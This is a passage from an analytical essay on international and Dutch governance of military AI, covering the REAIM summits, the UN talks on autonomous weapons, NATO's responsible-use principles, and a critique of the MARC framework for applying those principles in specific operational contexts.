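The last figure comes from *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026), a commentary from RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, which adds that 85 states attended. HCSS (2026) gives "more than 40". HCSS also reports that five GC REAIM commissioners presented the report in a plenary session there and that the commission held a closed meeting with experts. Its account does not mention Lindelauf.

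Pathways to Action refers to GC REAIM's report, and HCSS presents this as proof of the commission's influence. However, RSIS found that Pathways to Action includes only two of the report's five core recommendations, those on law and ethics and on national policies. It omits the nuclear agreement, the permanent dialogue and the expert network. A government can carry out the two included recommendations largely by itself, while the three omitted ones would require governments to bind themselves or pay for something together.

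RSIS thinks the nuclear omission was predictable because nuclear-armed states do not want conditions on their arsenals. All of them had either voted against a 2025 General Assembly resolution on AI and nuclear weapons or abstained. States that oppose nuclear weapons may also have pressed for the omission. Several Latin American and Caribbean states had said in Afina's consultations that they disliked the nuclear passage in the Blueprint, since it could seem to legitimise weapons they want to abolish.

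RSIS attributes the lower number of endorsements to a loss of momentum during the delay, poor relations between the United States and China, and new tensions between the United States and Europe, including over Greenland. It rejects the idea that talks at the United Nations drew states away, because the Netherlands and South Korea themselves sponsored the General Assembly's resolutions on military AI. RSIS seems to dismiss that idea too quickly, since many states in Afina's consultations preferred the United Nations as a forum, and some said they lacked the money and staff to take part properly in both. Others had practical difficulties, such as seeing the Blueprint's text only at the summit or needing approval from several ministries. Some governments that did not endorse the Blueprint kept coming to the consultations, so not endorsing it doesn't always mean rejecting it.

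The decline still weakens the case for voluntary norms. In 2023 the Dutch ministers defended their broad approach partly by doubting that a treaty would work without the major military powers. Three years later, the two largest of those powers did not endorse REAIM's own document.

It was uncertain in February whether the summits would continue, but Harjani (2026) reports in *Framing Expectations for the Fourth REAIM Summit* that Kenya is to host a fourth in Nairobi on 7 and 8 April 2027. He expects the hosts will have to address what the summits offer that other international forums do not. Etyang (2026) notes in *Kenya to host global military AI summit in 2027* that it will be the first in Africa. That may help with another complaint from the consultations, that REAIM is Western-led.

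### The United Nations talks

Two separate processes are under way at the United Nations. The General Assembly has discussed military AI in general since 2024, and its second resolution on the subject called for a three-day informal exchange in Geneva in June 2026. Vestner and Cleobury (2026), in *AI in the Military Domain*, describe these discussions as a new forum on military AI. The older talks, under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, deal only with LAWS.

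In 2026 the expert group on lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS) produced a report with a "set of elements" for governing such weapons. *Human Responsibility and Accountability* (Willemsen, 2026), published by HCSS, points out that the report places few direct obligations on the companies that build them. It also recommends continuous legal reviews of modified systems. A software update can change how a weapon behaves after lawyers have approved it.

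Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, calls the expert group's report heavily watered down. He writes for Lex International, a group that campaigns for a treaty, but he gives a detailed account of what happened next. The convention's members met in Geneva in November 2026 to decide whether to start negotiations, which Brazil, Austria and five other countries had proposed. Halfway through the week, Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states in favour of binding rules (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*).

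The convention works by consensus, so any member can block a decision. During the last night the majority gave up one phrase after another to win over Russia and the United States. The "protocol", which would have been a treaty, became an "instrument" with binding and non-binding elements. At about two in the morning the draft still contained "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions", and Russia reportedly objected to both. By half past three, "negotiate" had become "elaborate" and the draft no longer mentioned prohibitions.

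Under the final text, states will "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" by 2028, but they have not settled whether it will be binding. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's head of disarmament, called this a "significant achievement" but conceded that one could see the glass as half empty, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). The pessimistic view is more convincing, since either Russia or the United States can veto the next step too.

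Løvold concludes that states which want binding rules will have to pursue them elsewhere. Groups of states did this for landmines in 1997 and for cluster munitions in 2008, and the United States, Russia and China never joined either treaty. A treaty on autonomous weapons made this way would probably lack them too, but unlike any REAIM document, it would bind the states that joined.

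## Turning principles into defence practice

Armed forces must work out what any rule on military AI, voluntary or binding, requires of a particular system on a particular mission. Lindelauf and Herwin Meerveld, his co-author on the 2023 paper, addressed this step in a policy note, *Context is Everything* (Meerveld and Lindelauf, 2025). It proposes a way of sorting military operations by their setting, so that officers and engineers can interpret general principles separately for each one. Meerveld and Lindelauf wrote the note as experts for GC REAIM, which released it at a meeting in Abu Dhabi in May 2025. The experts chose their own subjects, and their notes do not represent the commission's views.

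### NATO's six principles

The principles in question come from the AI strategy that NATO adopted in 2021. There are six principles of responsible use:

- **lawfulness:** AI has to comply with national and international law;
- **responsibility and accountability:** people have to use judgement and care, and someone has to answer for the result;
- **explainability and traceability:** people have to be able to understand an output and reconstruct how it came about;
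- **reliability:** a system needs a defined use, and has to work safely and securely within it;
- **governability:** operators have to be able to notice when a system misbehaves and switch it off;
- **bias mitigation:** developers and users have to take steps to reduce unintended bias.

According to another expert note in the same series, published by HCSS (2025), states write such principles because no law deals specifically with military AI and governments are unsure how to interpret existing law. The United Nations expert group on LAWS was considering whether to refer to some of these principles in its text, so their meaning could eventually matter in law.

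NATO created a Data and Artificial Intelligence Review Board to help its members apply the principles. In 2023 the board began work on a certification standard that would turn the principles into concrete checks. In its revised 2024 strategy, NATO added that its members' test facilities need to be able to determine whether an AI application meets the principles. Meerveld and Lindelauf argue that the right pass mark for such a test depends on where and how an armed force uses the system.

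Their main example is transparency. An autonomous underwater vehicle that searches for mines relies on signals distorted by currents, salinity and noise from ships and animals. It can only estimate how likely an object is to be a mine, and it often has to act at once, with little help from an operator. A mistake could sink a ship. Transparency here means showing the operator how confident the system is, in a form that is quick to understand, and having a safe fallback.

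A satellite avoiding debris follows a fairly predictable orbit, and its operators usually decide over hours or days whether to change course. A mistake could destroy the satellite and scatter more debris in the path of other operators' satellites. Here, transparency means recording the calculations so that engineers can audit them before and after the manoeuvre.

The example shows that one standard of transparency would not suit both systems. The difference comes mostly from the time available and the quality of the data, and the example is weaker evidence that it comes from sea and space themselves. An underwater vehicle that maps the seabed for a week leaves plenty of time for review, while a satellite that detects a missile launch leaves minutes.

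### Seventy-five contexts

Meerveld and Lindelauf's answer is the MARC framework (Military AI Responsibility Contextualisation), which they had developed in an earlier paper with colleagues. It describes a military setting along three dimensions:

| Dimension | Options |
|---|---|
| Domain | Land, sea, air, space, cyberspace |
| Type of operation | Offensive kinetic, offensive non-kinetic, defensive kinetic, defensive non-kinetic, service and support |
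| Phase of conflict | Peace, grey zone, high-intensity warfare |

Kinetic operations use physical force, such as bombs. Non-kinetic operations use other means, such as hacking, jamming or propaganda. The grey zone is hostile activity below the threshold of war, such as sabotage or disinformation. Combining five domains, five types of operation and three phases gives 75 contexts.

A bombing raid in a major war is one context (air, offensive kinetic, high-intensity warfare). Software that predicts when army trucks will need repairs at home is another (land, service and support, peace). Bias mitigation applies to both, but a biased image-recognition model used in the raid might mistake a family's van for a military vehicle, while biased repair software might cause the army to order the wrong spare parts. Testing the repair software as thoroughly as the image-recognition model would be excessive.

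Users of the framework identify the context and then work out for themselves what each principle requires there. With NATO's six principles, that makes 450 separate questions. Meerveld and Lindelauf think the effort is worthwhile because operators and data scientists who lack clear guidance apply the principles inconsistently, which can reduce trust in the systems and damage NATO's moral authority.

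### A cyber agent in a power grid

They define the setting most precisely for an autonomous cyber agent, used in cyberspace as part of a defensive, non-kinetic operation in the grey zone. Such an agent is software that monitors a network, identifies problems and acts without waiting for a person. It might detect unusual traffic, isolate an infected computer or respond to a flood of requests meant to overload a server. Prototypes have existed for years. In the Cyber Grand Challenge, a contest run by DARPA, the US defence research agency, programs found and repaired software flaws without human help.

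Suppose an agent defending a country's electricity grid detects an intruder in the computer that controls a substation. It has a few seconds to respond, too little time for an officer to approve each step. Disconnecting the substation would stop the intruder but might also cut the power to a hospital. Meerveld and Lindelauf hold that proportionality is especially important here, and that the agent has to neutralise the intrusion without disrupting civilian services or raising political tension. If the attack came through a server abroad, hacking that server in return could violate another state's sovereignty, so the agent should probably not be allowed to do it.

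This differs from proportionality in the law of war, which compares the civilian harm expected from an attack with its military advantage. In the grid case, the main comparison is between the response and the intrusion. Meerveld and Lindelauf do not draw this contrast, but it is good evidence for their thesis, because proportionality involves a different test below the threshold of war.

Accountability changes too, because nobody can supervise every action. Meerveld and Lindelauf move it to what they call strategic oversight, which requires people to make sure beforehand that the agent will behave predictably and that others can explain what it does. In practice, whoever set its limits and approved its tests would have to answer for a blackout. Traceability would require a log from which investigators could establish what triggered the agent, which options it had and why it chose one. Meerveld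 and Lindelauf also want cooperation with civilian agencies. The grid operator should presumably know in advance what the agent may disconnect.

The case still leaves open how to divide the blame among the people who exercised oversight. Lindelauf discussed a similar question about a misdirected drone on the radio in 2024.

### Human control in combat

Meerveld and Lindelauf contrast the cyber agent with high-intensity combat, where "ethical and legal standards demand full human control over weapon systems". *Capturing the design space of meaningful human control in military systems* quotes three official texts that require less than full control: the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, the REAIM Blueprint and a British defence policy. All three use the word "appropriate" to describe the human role.

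Navies do not practise full human control over every weapon either. The Goalkeeper, a Dutch-built gun that protects ships, can detect an incoming missile, aim and fire automatically, because a sailor would react too slowly. In the framework's terms, this is a defensive kinetic operation at sea in high-intensity warfare. A navy that took "full human control" literally would have to give up the gun's automatic mode, even though that mode endangers civilians far less than an autonomous weapon in a city would. The sentence is therefore hard to reconcile with the authors' view that everything depends on context.

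It also conflicts somewhat with what they write about drone swarms that watch an area, for example to find explosives or casualties in a city. They note that supervising many drones at once overloads an operator, and conclude that meaningful human control requires flexible autonomy, in which the swarm can take over more or fewer tasks as conditions change. They are writing about surveillance, but an operator directing armed drones would face the same overload, probably with enemy jamming as well.

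### A database of military AI failures

Meerveld and Lindelauf want armed forces to record AI failures in a shared database, as the aviation industry does with accidents, to improve the guidance for each context over time. An AI Incident Database already exists for civilian failures. Military entries would use standard categories, such as a system's goal, its method and the way it failed. Users could then look up what went wrong in comparable MARC contexts, and trainers could turn the entries into simulations.

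The database would grade incidents by severity, from a minor sensor misreading to an autonomous weapon misfiring. This would help an armed force decide what to investigate first, but a grade based only on the outcome could mislead, because a misreading that does no harm in one case could put a bus on a target list in another. It would be better to grade a fault by the harm it could plausibly have caused.

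Reporting would be mandatory, on the model of the European Union's AI Act, which requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents. The Act excludes AI used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, so governments would have to create the duty themselves for the systems that Meerveld and Lindelauf have in mind. *Automated regulatory compliance for AI systems in the security domain* notes that individual states regulate defence AI, while NATO issues recommendations. EU rules can still apply to a product that a company also sells on the civilian market, subject to exemptions. They might therefore require a company that supplied the same software to a police force and an army to report a failure in police use, but not the same failure in military use.

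Secrecy is a bigger obstacle than the gap in the law. The proposal includes cooperation with universities, industry and international defence bodies, but it does not specify who could read the entries or what would happen to a unit that concealed a failure. Someone would also have to establish that AI contributed to an incident. Months after the bombing of the school in Minab, it was still unclear whether AI had contributed.

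### Structured dialogue

The other proposal is to use guidance ethics, a method of structured discussion that Verbeek and Tijink described in 2020. Participants try to agree on how to use a technology well in a particular setting, rather than pass a general verdict on it. For military AI, the procedure would have four steps:

1. Analysts describe the case and place it in the MARC framework.
2. Operators, planners, engineers, ethicists, lawyers and policymakers discuss which values are at stake.
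3. They write down possible courses of action, with the arguments for each.
4. They enter the results in an online MARC repository and revise them as experience grows.

In the grid case, no participant could write the guidance alone. An engineer might explain that the agent cannot tell whether a power line serves a hospital or a warehouse. The grid company could then list the lines that the agent must never cut, and a lawyer could check the rules for attacks from abroad.

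*Establishing human responsibility and accountability at early stages of the lifecycle* offers some support for this approach. It describes lawyers who know the international debate but not the engineering, and engineers who know the technology but not the law of war or how people will later use their systems. A discussion before the design is final could fill some of these gaps. However, Meerveld and Lindelauf's list of participants does not include the civilians who would suffer from a mistake, although it leaves room for "other relevant actors". They also give no rule for handling disagreements among the participants, which are likely in the cases where guidance matters most.

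### What the framework leaves undecided

People can use MARC to sort cases, but they must still decide each case themselves. Two officers could agree that a targeting tool belongs to a certain context and that reliability matters there, yet disagree about whether a 5% error rate is acceptable. Meerveld and Lindelauf do not claim otherwise, since they call their approach "non-deterministic". *Operationalising responsible AI in the military domain*, a peer-reviewed article published on 6 October 2025, presents the final version of the framework. It describes MARC as a structured approach that facilitates an assessment, and aims to help close the gap between principles and practical guidelines. The framework could achieve this modest aim by making people ask the right questions.

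Real missions also cross the categories. A drone may film a street to support a patrol, and an hour later the same footage may supply the coordinates for a strike. Meerveld and Lindelauf acknowledge that the lines between offensive and defensive, or kinetic and non-kinetic, are often unclear, especially when an adversary mixes military and other means. They reply that users can combine several contexts into a subset. That works if the requirements are compatible. If one context requires speed and another requires careful review, a user needs to know which takes priority, and the note gives no rule for this. Applying the strictest requirement among the contexts involved would be a sensible default, at least where lives are at stake.

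The three phases also do not cover wars like the one in Uruzgan, a province of Afghanistan where Dutch troops fought insurgents for years. That conflict was neither a grey zone nor high-intensity warfare. The law of war applied, and soldiers constantly had to tell fighters from farmers. Many of the hardest questions about AI and civilians would arise in such a war.

Wood and colleagues single out the 2025 paper for its close attention to context, and agree that whether a use is permissible usually depends more on context than on the system itself. But they insist that people should also specify the type of system, and MARC has no dimension for this. The same patrol could be supported by a facial recognition tool, which might identify the wrong man, and a language model that drafts briefings, which might include a false statement. *Stop Saying "AI"* discusses military systems under ten headings,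 from intelligence processing to office work. Adding these to MARC as a fourth dimension would increase the number of contexts from 75 to 750.

Even 75 would take more than six years to fill at one guidance ethics session a month, and the early results would need revision before the last ones were ready. An armed force would do better to start with the few contexts where it already uses AI or soon will. The categories also seem to have been unsettled in May 2025, because one example in the note refers to "peace operations" in space, which is not among the five types of operation.

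The authors discuss deepfakes as a threat that armed forces have to detect, and say that detection must respect privacy and human rights. They don't discuss whether an army may make deepfakes itself, as in the fictitious scenario of 2022. That question clearly fits in MARC under offensive non-kinetic operations.

Assaad and Hepworth (2025), who wrote another note for the commission, also argue that responsible AI should be specific to its context, and they organise it around the stages of a system's life. But no public record shows that any armed force has tried MARC in an operation or an exercise, or adopted it as policy, so it is unknown whether it leads to better decisions than a good checklist.

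### Dutch defence practice

The Dutch defence ministry's data science and AI strategy for 2023–2027, which predates the framework, included plans to develop a system for verification, validation and accreditation. Verification checks whether engineers built a system to its specification, and validation checks whether it does what its users need in realistic conditions. Accreditation is the formal approval that follows. The ministry was also writing ethical norms for algorithms into its internal policy.

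Research was further along. The ELSA Lab Defence, a partnership of universities and defence bodies that studies ethical, legal and societal aspects of AI, worked on realistic cases such as terrain analysis for helicopter missions. It asked, among other things, when to prefer a simpler model that is less accurate but easier to explain. This case-by-case work resembles what MARC calls for.

By May 2026 the defence ministry was still studying how to verify and validate military AI for safe use, according to the Tweede Kamer's *Vragen van de leden Jagtenberg en El Boujdaini* (2026), which contains questions from two D66 members of parliament and the government's answers. The defence minister, Dilan Yeşilgöz-Zegerius, and two state secretaries wrote that the ministry was also working on a responsible way to acquire AI. They endorsed NATO's principles but did not mention MARC.

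They also said that suitable data for training military AI was scarce, and that the ministry was considering alternatives such as synthetic (computer-generated) data. Before using a model in operations, the ministry would check its outputs, for example in a simulated environment. Simulation is a sensible first step, but it tests a system only in situations its designers thought to include. If developers also trained the model on synthetic data, the same wrong assumptions could affect both the training and the test.

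The ministry has little time. According to Dutch IT Channel's *Defensie zet onbemande systemen centraal*, the 2026 defence white paper calls for unmanned systems to produce more than half of the armed forces' operational effects within five years. These systems need not be autonomous, since a pilot can steer a drone from the ground, but many will use AI to navigate or recognise objects. A validation method that is ready only after they enter service would be of limited use.

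Lindelauf returned to *De Strateeg* in November 2026 for two episodes with Paul Verhagen, a specialist in technology and geopolitics at HCSS. HCSS's summary of the 22 November episode (*De Strateeg*, 2026) attributes to Verhagen the view that the digital world is breaking up into competing American, Chinese and European blocs. According to its summary of the 29 November episode, "experts" consider Dutch defence a leader in adopting AI and applying it in military operations. That summary also describes dependence on American technology as a continuing weakness and suggests that digital infrastructure may be a greater challenge than military technology.

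HCSS does not attribute these later statements to either guest, so they are not evidence of what Lindelauf said. The claim about leadership also has no comparison or measure to support it. It may well be true, but a ministry can lead in adopting AI and still lack a settled way to validate it, and the ministers' answers in May suggest that this was the case in the Netherlands.

The Dutch government is trying to reduce its dependence on American technology. NPO Radio 1's *Defensie bouwt met Duitsland aan eigen cloud* reports that Derk Boswijk, state secretary for defence, is working with Germany on a defence cloud that should be ready in early 2028, because losing access to American services could seriously affect the Dutch armed forces. The armed forces also rely on software from the American company Palantir to process information and direct operations. Monterie (2026) reports in *Nederlandse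 leger vervangt over twee jaar Palantir* that Boswijk expects a European alternative before the end of 2028.

This dependence affects how far the ministry can apply NATO's principles in any context. Traceability is difficult if a supplier will not let the ministry inspect how its software produced a recommendation, and governability is weaker if a supplier can change or withdraw the software. Ownership is not one of MARC's dimensions. A European supplier would reduce the risk of an American cut-off, but the ministry would still have to negotiate access to the code, test results and failure records.
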